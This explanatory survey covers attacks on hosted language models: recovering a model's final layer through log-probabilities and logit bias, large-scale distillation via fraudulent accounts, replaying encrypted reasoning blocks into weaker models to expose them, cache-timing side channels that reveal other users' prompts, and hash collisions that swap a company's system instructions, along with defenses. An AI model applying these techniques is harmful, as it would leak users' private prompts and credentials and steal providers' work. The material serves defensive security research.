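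Some API options make copying easier. One returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens, which developers use to judge how confident the model was. Another lets the client set a logit bias, a number added to a token's logit, for example to discourage the model from using a certain word. Together, these options can expose the model's last layer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If the client can see this reasoning, it reveals little about the weights but is very good material for training an imitation.

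### Recovering the last layer

Just before a language model picks a token, it has reduced the text so far to a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. The last layer W turns this into a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

W has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, which is usually much larger than d. The 65-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a d of 8,192. Its 32,000 logits can't vary independently, because only 8,192 numbers determine them.

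Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and d = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector h | Logits z |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that C is twice A plus B. Any further prompt would also give some combination of A and B. If the attacker makes each prompt's logits a column of a matrix, the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) can't exceed d, however many prompts they add.

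A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds this number. The matrix above has singular values of about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Two of them aren't zero, so d = 2. With a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into small numbers, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues found the drop almost exactly at 2,048 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose d is 2,048.

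The logits also reveal W, up to an unknown transformation. The attacker can use the logits for A and B as the two columns of a substitute layer, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Multiplying this layer by the vector (2, 1) gives exactly the logits for C, although the model's real hidden vector was (5, 5). In general, for any invertible d-by-d matrix G,

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

so the attacker obtains W G without learning G.

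### What it cost and what the providers changed

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let clients add a bias of up to 100 to as many as 300 tokens. A large bias B could lift any token i into the top five, beside a reference token R. Each log-probability y is the token's logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token in that position, so subtracting one from the other cancels it:

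zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each request revealed four logits relative to R, and repeating it across the vocabulary gave the full list.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | d | Cost of finding d | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
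| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of d were correct. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, and it matched the real layer almost exactly after they corrected for G. They chose not to recover the other three layers, to protect the models.

This was the first time anyone had extracted exact weights from a commercial language model, but the last layer alone is far from a working copy. In the Llama example, it has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the earlier layers aren't simple multiplications. An attacker mainly learned the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size.

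OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the logit bias would be the simplest defense, but developers use it to force answers into a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack and preserve some of that control. Providers could also refuse requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. This would disrupt developers less, but it would only make the attack about ten times more expensive, because an attacker can still find the logits by trial and error using the bias alone.

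*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports an independent discovery of the same leak. It argues that the benefits outweigh the harm to providers, because customers can use the leak to detect when a provider has changed the model. This view is reasonable because the leak reveals so little of the model.

Later work has not produced a practical way to extract the rest of a large model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theory of stealing whole models through queries, starting with hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than today's models. Log-probabilities can also leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the top 20 logits, about as many as real APIs expose, can reveal details that the user's question didn't ask about. Operators of private models therefore have good reason to turn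 off log-probabilities and logit bias unless customers need them.

### How an imitation compares with stolen weights

To distil a model, an imitator sends it many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = − Σ log P(next token of the answer | question and answer so far)

where P is the probability the student gives to the token that the original model, the "teacher", actually wrote. This needs only text, so turning off log-probabilities doesn't prevent it.

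The teacher's output is more useful for training the student when it includes reasoning. A final answer gives only the result, while the reasoning shows how the teacher divided up the problem and what it tried, so the student can learn those steps directly.

An attacker who steals the weights gets all the model's abilities, including ones they never thought to test. An attacker who copies the model through its API gets only the abilities that show up in the answers they collected, and still needs a base model and the computing power to train it. But they avoid the break-in and the large file transfer, and they can choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or train on answers from several models.

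The teacher's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to the student, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic also says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges (each a request and its answer) than the campaigns below collected. Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close an imitation comes to the original. Most public experiments use students with fewer than 10 billion weights, so their results may be a poor guide to what a large laboratory could achieve.

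### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories bought access from proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns, some of them far larger.

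| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

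The September totals cover very different periods. DeepSeek's campaign averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average if Alibaba's exchanges were spread over all three months.

Some exchanges did not become training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own research. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Some contained passwords and company documents that the customers didn't know were going to Anthropic.

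Anthropic attributes the campaigns to specific laboratories with "high confidence". In February, it cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

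This would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and in its February post it used the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Shared proxy services make attribution harder too. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts Alibaba used.

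Other American organisations have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

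The advisory gives the accusation official support but contains errors. It says DeepSeek copied a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", yet the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model's weights. These mistakes are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but they don't disprove its main accusation.

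China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson, who had not read the reports, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Neither ministry addressed the evidence about accounts.

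The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the fake accounts, the breach of its terms and the scale. Fortune (2026) places the dispute in a longer debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Creating accounts with stolen payment cards is fraud, whatever the requests are for. It is less clear what a company may do with answers it has paid for honestly, or with transcripts that somebody else has published.

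### Limiting and linking accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. An honest developer with a busy coding agent could easily send that many, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also stop many paying customers.

Linking accounts works better, because thousands of near-identical requests for the same narrow skill across a group of accounts are suspicious even if each one looks harmless. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods, timing or wording, tries to identify the organisation behind them, and bans them together. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group, so bans made the campaign harder to run but didn't end it.

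These checks also affect honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, but a new customer with a large project does the same. Anthropic can require users it suspects to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It doesn't publish how often it challenges or bans honest users. A check that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of 10 million honest accounts would affect 10,000 of them. When a distiller uses a stolen API key, blocking the key also cuts off the company that owns it.

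Account checks do little to prevent copying from transcripts that real users produced. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought exchanges from resellers that had recorded their customers' conversations. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to run its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Requests collected in these ways come from many people with ordinary purposes, so they lack the repetition that makes a distillation campaign detectable.

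### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning. They return an encrypted copy of it, sometimes with a summary. The client sends this copy back with the next request, so the model can continue its reasoning without the provider storing it.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that, at all three providers, these encrypted blocks weren't tied to one conversation, user or model. A client could therefore pass a leading model's block to a cheaper model from the same company, which had weaker protections and could be prompted to write out the contents. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks would cost about $720. They had no original text to compare with, but the length of the recovered reasoning closely matched the number of tokens the providers had billed.

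Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot used a similar method on Claude, replaying blocks in new sessions. The researchers' attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them to the providers. The researchers recommend tying each block to its user and conversation, or keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers, which requires more storage. In its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the text before the hidden reasoning. This may inconvenience some developers who edit that text for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation.

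Encryption also created a privacy problem for honest users. Developers had published session logs containing encrypted blocks they could not read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public logs and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. Some of the private information appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so a developer who had carefully cleaned the visible text would still have leaked it.

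Hiding all of a model's reasoning doesn't prevent distillation, because an imitator can generate substitute reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to produce plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and the provider's short summary. They used this model to add reasoning to answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Llama scored 52.4 percent on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 16.4 percent when trained on only the summaries and answers.

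That gap probably overstates the benefit, because training on bare answers can make a student worse. Training on bare answers from another teacher, DeepSeek's R1, lowered a Qwen model's score from 71.2 to 61.0 percent. Panfilov and colleagues report that the same Qwen model reached 76.0 percent when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers with invented reasoning. Compared with its score before any of this training, the gain is 4.8 points, much smaller than the gap.

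*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports that student models can learn better from invented reasoning than from the original model's real reasoning. Student models with 9 billion weights learned from 5,000 answers by Anthropic's Fable 5. The student given Fable 5's own reasoning scored 64.6 percent on HumanEval+, a programming test, and 52.4 percent on another programming test. The student given reasoning invented in the style of its own model family scored 68.3 and 59.5 percent.

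These differences are too small to support such a strong conclusion. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the gap there is six problems. Wang trained each student only once, and the score of the student trained on real reasoning fluctuated between 34 and 66 percent during training. Wang is also promoting a service that sells such reasoning. When Wang tried Zhang and colleagues' method on answers from another OpenAI model, the student finished with only 3.7 percent on HumanEval+. Invented reasoning can work, but its quality seems to matter a great deal.

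Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. It also stops honest customers from checking how the model reached an answer.

### Altering the answers

A provider can instead keep the reasoning visible but change it so that a student model learns less from it. One early method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the model picks tokens. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) finds that this method can spoil the reasoning even when the final answer is correct, for example by making the model switch languages halfway through. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that such oddities reduce users' trust and help distillers recognise and discard the altered text.

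*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from having another language model rewrite the reasoning. The rewritten text still reads naturally and reaches the right answer. Students trained on it scored below 20 percent on two mathematics tests, a drop of up to 61.3 percent compared with students trained on the original reasoning. Paraphrasing the text before training made the students' scores worse.

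The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3 percent on one test and 22 percent on the other because the rewriting model, which had about 120 billion weights, corrected mistakes made by the teacher, which had 7 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do this, so these results don't show that its honest users would lose no accuracy. The company would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer, and customers would wait longer.

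The experiments used student models with 3 billion weights or fewer and tested only two ways of getting around the defense. They did not test discarding the rewritten reasoning and generating new reasoning from the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did. Rewriting would probably do little against that attack, because it deliberately keeps the answer correct.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing why. A banned customer would at least know about the ban and could appeal. The agencies also say that some distillers already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

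Ma and colleagues also tested a watermark, which seems to harm honest users least. They hid an association between a secret trigger and a certain response in 10 percent of the reasoning texts, and students trained on these texts learned it. With 20 test questions, the researchers recognised at least 99 percent of the copied models and wrongly accused at most 2 percent of the others. The teacher's accuracy didn't fall. A watermark could give a provider evidence of copying that outsiders can check, which the accusations of 2026 lack, but it can't prevent copying. The provider must also be able to query the suspected model, so a laboratory that used its copy only internally would escape detection.

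## Leaks and interference between users of one server

Ordinary requests can also reveal information about a server's other users. Users share a cache and their requests run in the same batches, so one user's request can affect how quickly the server answers another user, and sometimes whether the answer is right.

### How a fast reply gives away a prompt

Prefix caching lets a server skip prefill for a prompt opening it has already processed, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured a saving of about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 repeated tokens and 300 milliseconds for 4,096 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

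An attacker can use this difference to test a guess about another user's prompt. They send the guessed text and request only one token, so that prefill takes up most of the waiting time. If all users share one cache, an unusually fast reply means somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Providers say they keep cached prompts for five minutes to 24 hours, so the attacker doesn't have to be online at the same time as the victim.

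The reply doesn't identify the sender, and the attacker must already have the exact text. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons the reply could still be valuable. For example, someone with a supposedly leaked system prompt could find out whether it is genuine, and someone with a copy of a document could learn that another customer is processing it.

An attacker who knows only the beginning of a prompt can try to recover the rest by adding each possible next token in turn, keeping the one that brings a fast reply, and repeating. In laboratory tests for *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether a single token was cached. They recovered system prompts with an average accuracy of 89 percent, using about 111 requests per token. After they reported the attack to SGLang's developers, the developers began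 working with them on a solution.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, doubt that such an attack would work on a real service. The laboratory attack ran locally without network delays, used knowledge of what the prompts were likely to contain, and cleared the cache between measurements. Without clearing, the attacker's own guess would stay in the cache, so a second test of it would be fast even if nobody else had sent it.

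### What audits of commercial services found

Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt that shared its first 95 percent. The researchers compared the reply times with those for entirely new random prompts. Nobody else could plausibly have sent the same letters, so a consistent difference had to come from the first account's request. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if the chance of seeing it without caching was less than one in 100 million.

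They detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared caches between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so for a model that turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model shared entries only within a customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's, and both companies had documented this. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as separating organisations' caches or updating their documentation.

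Gu and colleagues couldn't recover an unknown prompt token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect whether one more token was cached. Their audit therefore shows that strangers could confirm a long guess about a prompt on several real services, but not that they could read arbitrary prompts.

### Gateways that bring the sharing back

A provider separates customers by account, but a gateway often sends all its customers' requests through one account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this removes the separation. In November and December 2025, Fahey sent matching prompts from two accounts to one model at each of three providers, first directly and then through the gateway OpenRouter. Fahey timed the replies and checked the number of cached tokens that some providers report with each one.

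| Provider | Two accounts, direct access | Two OpenRouter accounts | OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hits in all requests that reported a count | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in timing | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

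OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey received no answer after granting access. Customers can restore the separation by supplying their own provider keys, but they lose some of the gateway's convenience and pricing advantages.

The KeyPooling study found the same problem outside OpenRouter. Sun and colleagues connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none of the gateways gave each customer a separate provider credential. When customers shared a credential, all five let one customer see another's cache hits at both providers.

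One test for cache sharing between customers uses four requests. Customer A sends a new random text, customer B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends a different random text. If the provider reports cached tokens for the second and third requests but not for the first and fourth, B has read an entry that A created. A hit on the third request confirms that caching was working, and a miss on the fourth rules out a provider that reports hits for everything. The test doesn't depend on timing, so network delays can't hide the result.

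On OpenRouter, the researchers found sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 model labels, which carried about a third of the traffic they considered. On one route, they recovered eight consecutive unknown positions from a prompt they had planted themselves. Those positions held 16 bits of information, equivalent to four possible values each. A token of ordinary text can have thousands of possible values, so this result falls far short of reading a stranger's conversation.

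Gateways can't easily solve the problem by opening more provider accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace when customers use its API directly, and allows up to 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same cache, unless it marks their prompts to keep their cached entries separate.

### Whether a busy server hides the signal

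Other users' requests also delay replies, so they can hide the time saved by a cache hit. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this on a vLLM server that real users were using at the time. The measure compares the time saved with the normal variation in reply times:

d = (average time without a hit − average time with a hit) / variation

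Here, d is the time a cache hit saves divided by the variation in reply times. A hit that saves 60 milliseconds gives a d of 0.75 when reply times vary by 80 milliseconds and 0.2 when they vary by 300. The server's average d fell from 0.78 with ordinary traffic to 0.21 once two programs were sending extra requests, and adding more programs made no clear further difference. The same drop appeared on a two-GPU vLLM server, but two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

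These results suggest that laboratory studies on quiet servers overestimate how well the simplest attack would work. But Sun and Xiao worked around the noise by watching other requests instead of the guess.

An engine processes a limited number of tokens in each step and starts the next step as soon as that one ends. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, and the attacker sends a 1,000-token guess followed by several short requests. If the guess is in the cache, the engine skips its tokens, and every request behind it moves forward by 1,000 tokens. The replies to the short requests show the attacker which step each one finished in. In an experiment with a 1,024-token hit, all 16 requests behind the guess finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Each request got the full saving, so the attacker had 16 measurements of the same cache hit.

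Sun and Xiao score an attack by its advantage, which is

P(attacker answers "cached" when it is) − P(attacker answers "cached" when it isn't)

An attack's advantage ranges from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. The researchers replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on a vLLM server, at up to half the server's capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, one guess was enough for an advantage of at least 0.98. Timing the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text under load.

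In a more realistic test, a user asked questions about a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the server retrieved a relevant passage for each. An attacker who knew when the user asked a question could identify which of four candidate passages the server had retrieved 97 percent of the time on an idle server and 85 percent of the time at half capacity. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

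The researchers put the rate of false alarms below 0.61 percent, but even a rate that small matters if the attacker tests many unlikely guesses. If one guess in 1,000 were in the cache, a positive result might be right as little as 14 percent of the time. The attack also needs a short gap in other users' traffic, and it fails if the victim's entry has left the cache. Sun and Xiao didn't test it on a commercial service.

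### Hiding hits or separating users

A provider could keep one shared cache and try to disguise the hits. Delaying only the reply that had a hit doesn't help, because the requests behind it still finish early. Random delays are also a weak defense, since an attacker can average them out over many requests. Sun and Xiao applied the 20 milliseconds of random noise proposed in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) to their measurements, and the attack kept an advantage of at least 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, they had to delay replies by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, which was 9 to 16 times as long as the time the cache hits saved.

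They also prove that the conflict is unavoidable. If customers notice any benefit from other people's cached text, that benefit is itself a signal. For customers with ordinary rate limits,

average benefit ≤ R × k × ε

where ε is the largest advantage the provider will allow an attacker, k is the number of other accounts that send or hold the text, and R is the range of possible benefits. Suppose waiting times can range from 0 to 10 seconds, ten other accounts hold a text, and the provider allows an advantage of 0.01. Sharing that text can then save a customer at most one second on average. If the provider allows no leak at all, customers gain nothing from each other's text, although the provider might still save some energy.

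Salting deliberately gives up this benefit. A salt in the first block's fingerprint changes every later fingerprint, so two users with different salts can't reuse each other's entries even if they send identical text. *Governing the KV Cache* compares the parts of a larger defense and finds that the salt alone is enough to separate users' entries.

Giving each user a separate cache adds more computation when users have more text in common. If 100 people send the same 2,000-token instructions, a server with a shared cache processes 2,000 tokens, while one with separate caches processes 200,000. Each person's later requests can still reuse that person's own cache entries. Gu and colleagues expect the added computation to be small, because unrelated users rarely send the same long opening. That is less true of coding agents, whose built-in instructions are the same for every user. Sun and colleagues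 examined 17 such openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens.

Abu Bakar cites performance figures for SafeKV, a system that isolates only the cache entries it classifies as sensitive. With a 235-billion-parameter model, it reduced the extra wait for the first token from about 50 percent to 12 percent. It also processed up to 2.66 times as much work as a server with a fully divided cache. Full separation can therefore slow a server considerably when prompts overlap heavily, but a selective system can expose sensitive entries that it fails to identify.

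A simpler compromise is to share the public instructions and start the salt where the user's text begins. Sun and colleagues modelled this using 5,713 recorded request events and estimated that it would raise costs by only 1.7 to 2.5 percent. An attacker could still learn that someone had used the shared instructions. This would be harmless for a published coding agent, but it could matter to a company that keeps its system prompt secret.

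The program that can identify the users has to choose the salt. If the server is behind a gateway, that program is the gateway, since the engine may receive all requests as if they came from one customer. The gateway should derive the salt from the user's login and overwrite any value the client supplies. Otherwise, an attacker who learned another user's salt could send it.

### Leaks that salting doesn't stop

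A server can also leak saved data directly. llama.cpp can save a conversation's state and restore it later, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that it didn't check whose conversation a client was restoring. A client with a valid login recovered another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. Salting wouldn't prevent this, because the flaw is a missing permission check. The researchers reported the flaw to the developers. People who don't trust each other should have separate llama.cpp servers unless the operator has confirmed that the installed version makes this check.

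Someone who can watch the network may learn about a conversation without using the server. Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its approximate length or when it was sent. If each streamed token travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the token lengths. Token lengths of 1, 4 and 6 characters could fit many phrases, but a long series of lengths fits far fewer.

Weiss and co-workers partly reconstructed encrypted answers this way in 2024, according to Gu and colleagues. Other researchers used the delays between packets. Some engines speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. With this method, predictable text arrives in larger bursts than surprising text, so the pattern of bursts reveals information about the answer's content. Microsoft's Whisper Leak (2025) also exploits the size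 and timing of encrypted traffic.

Padding every packet to the same size would hide the lengths of individual tokens, but not the delays between them or the rough length of the whole answer. A service could also collect tokens and send them at regular intervals, but the text would appear less smoothly and users would wait slightly longer. Neither change requires giving up any cache reuse.

### Two texts with the same fingerprint

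An attacker who can make two texts share a fingerprint can change other users' answers, whereas timing attacks only read from the cache. For example, if a fingerprint were the sum of the token numbers, the sequences (20, 30) and (10, 40) would both have the fingerprint 50. An engine that had stored results for one sequence would then use them for the other.

vLLM's fingerprints were much better than this, but they came from Python's built-in hash function, which isn't designed to resist deliberate collisions. This flaw is CVE-2025-25183. An attacker first sends a harmful prompt constructed to have the same fingerprint as a company's standard instructions. When a customer later sends the real instructions, the engine finds the fingerprint in its cache and reuses the results for the attacker's text. The customer's prompt looks correct, and nobody has replaced the model, but the model answers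 as if it had received different instructions.

*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a cache-collision attack on vLLM 0.6.4. Finding a collision took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost much less than a dollar. The colliding prompt produced a cache hit every time, and the injected instructions changed the model's answers.

The attacker has to know the company's instructions exactly and share a cache with its users. Popular instructions are also hard to attack, because constant use keeps the correct results in the cache. But some chat services include the date in their instructions, so the text changes once a day and the server has to compute the results again. That gives the attacker a brief chance to act before the correct results are cached.

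The same study found a similar flaw in vLLM's cache for images. vLLM calculated each image's fingerprint from its pixel values but not its dimensions. Two images with the same values in the same order can look different if their rows have different lengths. A moderation system might therefore approve a harmful image because the cache supplied the results for a harmless one.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding randomness to the fingerprints and using a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find collisions. vLLM's developers adopted these fixes. LMDeploy's prompt cache used the same Python function. Its developers had acknowledged the problem, but the study doesn't list them among those who had fixed it. SGLang's prompt cache wasn't vulnerable to this attack because it compares the tokens themselves. Secret salts also help, because an attacker who doesn't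 know a user's salt can't calculate which fingerprint to imitate.

### Testing many requests at once

Researchers found these flaws by examining a particular part of the cache. Other failures appear only when several valid requests overlap with a particular timing, so testing one request at a time won't find them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that searches for such failures. A fuzzer tests a program with large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Each of GRIEF's inputs is a timetable of requests from several clients, including when each client starts a request, cancels it or disconnects.

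GRIEF runs a timetable of requests on a live server, observes the result, changes the timetable and tries again. It may move a request by a few milliseconds, add or remove one, or join parts of two timetables. It favours combinations that put pressure on the scheduler or the KV cache. Each request belongs to a prompt family whose text never changes, so if the answer to a request differs between runs, the cause must be something other than the prompt.

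GRIEF makes three kinds of check:

- **Behaviour.** It looks for crashes, timeouts, very slow first tokens, damaged answers and cache memory that the server never releases.
- **Consistency.** It compares answers to the same prompt in different runs.
- **Cache records.** It follows the blocks of the KV cache and looks for suspicious reuse, such as one request receiving a block that belongs to another. It reports such a problem only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeated runs.

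The consistency check needs care because identical prompts can produce different answers on a healthy server. GPUs round numbers, and the rounding changes slightly when the server groups requests differently. If two next tokens have almost the same probability, that slight change may alter which one the model chooses and everything that follows.

GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious timetable with random sampling turned off and asks the server for log-probabilities. It finds the first token where the two answers differ and calculates

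Δ = log P(token in the replay) − log P(token in the original)

using the probabilities from the replay. If the replay gives its own token 48 percent and the original token 47 percent, Δ is about 0.02, and rounding could explain the change. If the probabilities are 95 and 0.1 percent, Δ is about 6.9, which points to a fault in the server. GRIEF dismisses the case if the original token is still among the likeliest and Δ is below a set limit. It may therefore miss a real fault that happens to strike where two tokens are nearly tied.

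The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities in the text, but the entries in their table add up to 13. Both totals include 10 that the engines' developers confirmed. The breakdown here uses the table because the text doesn't divide its total by engine.

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or poor separation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
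| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or stall | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One crash occurred when SGLang served a model with several adapters. Each request was valid, but a certain combination made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters it had loaded, and the server stopped. GRIEF found this in about two minutes. A person might have needed much longer, because the server kept answering normally for a while between the cause and the crash.

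### Wrong answers from a server that seems healthy

The most worrying case is CVE-2026-7141, in which one user's request appeared to change the answers that vLLM gave to others. Zhao and colleagues studied it with Qwen3-8B and school-level arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside a normal request, and ten times beside a request that triggered the fault.

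In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 more from a relative. When the server processed this problem alone, the model gave the correct total, 24 + 48 + 15 = 87, in all ten runs. When the server processed it together with the triggering request, the model answered 63 every time because it left out the first 24. The explanation was still fluent and the answer was in the usual format. An operator looking for error messages would not have noticed the mistake.

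Other answers failed differently. In one, the model correctly reached 20, then kept checking its work until it hit the length limit. The automatic grader took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer. The user would have seen a confused response, but the model never concluded that the answer was 40.

The attacker couldn't control what the wrong answer said. When the researchers tried two unrelated texts in the triggering request, the victim's answer stayed exactly the same. An attacker could use the fault to make a service unreliable, but the experiment didn't show a way to insert a chosen false statement into the answer or read the victim's prompt.

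The researchers blame old data left in the KV cache and list the flaw among those that developers confirmed, but OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks the entry as disputed. Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141* quotes a third party who suggests that the different answers could result from normal rounding when vLLM groups requests differently. An earlier description in NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail* recommended a patch for versions up to 0.19.0, but Tenable reports that it didn't solve the problem.

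The experiment offers some evidence against the rounding explanation, because a normal neighbouring request also changes how vLLM groups its work but didn't change the answers. The test with unrelated texts fits both explanations, since the neighbouring request's wording wouldn't matter if its size and timing caused a rounding difference. vLLM has a setting that keeps results the same however it groups requests, and repeating the experiment with it turned on would help show which explanation is right.

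INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) scores the flaw at 2.9 under CVSS 4.0 and 5.6 under version 3. Those scores may be right for a chatbot whose users check its answers. A company that feeds answers directly into another program has more reason to worry, because under either explanation a stranger's request can change its results.

### One customer who stops everyone else

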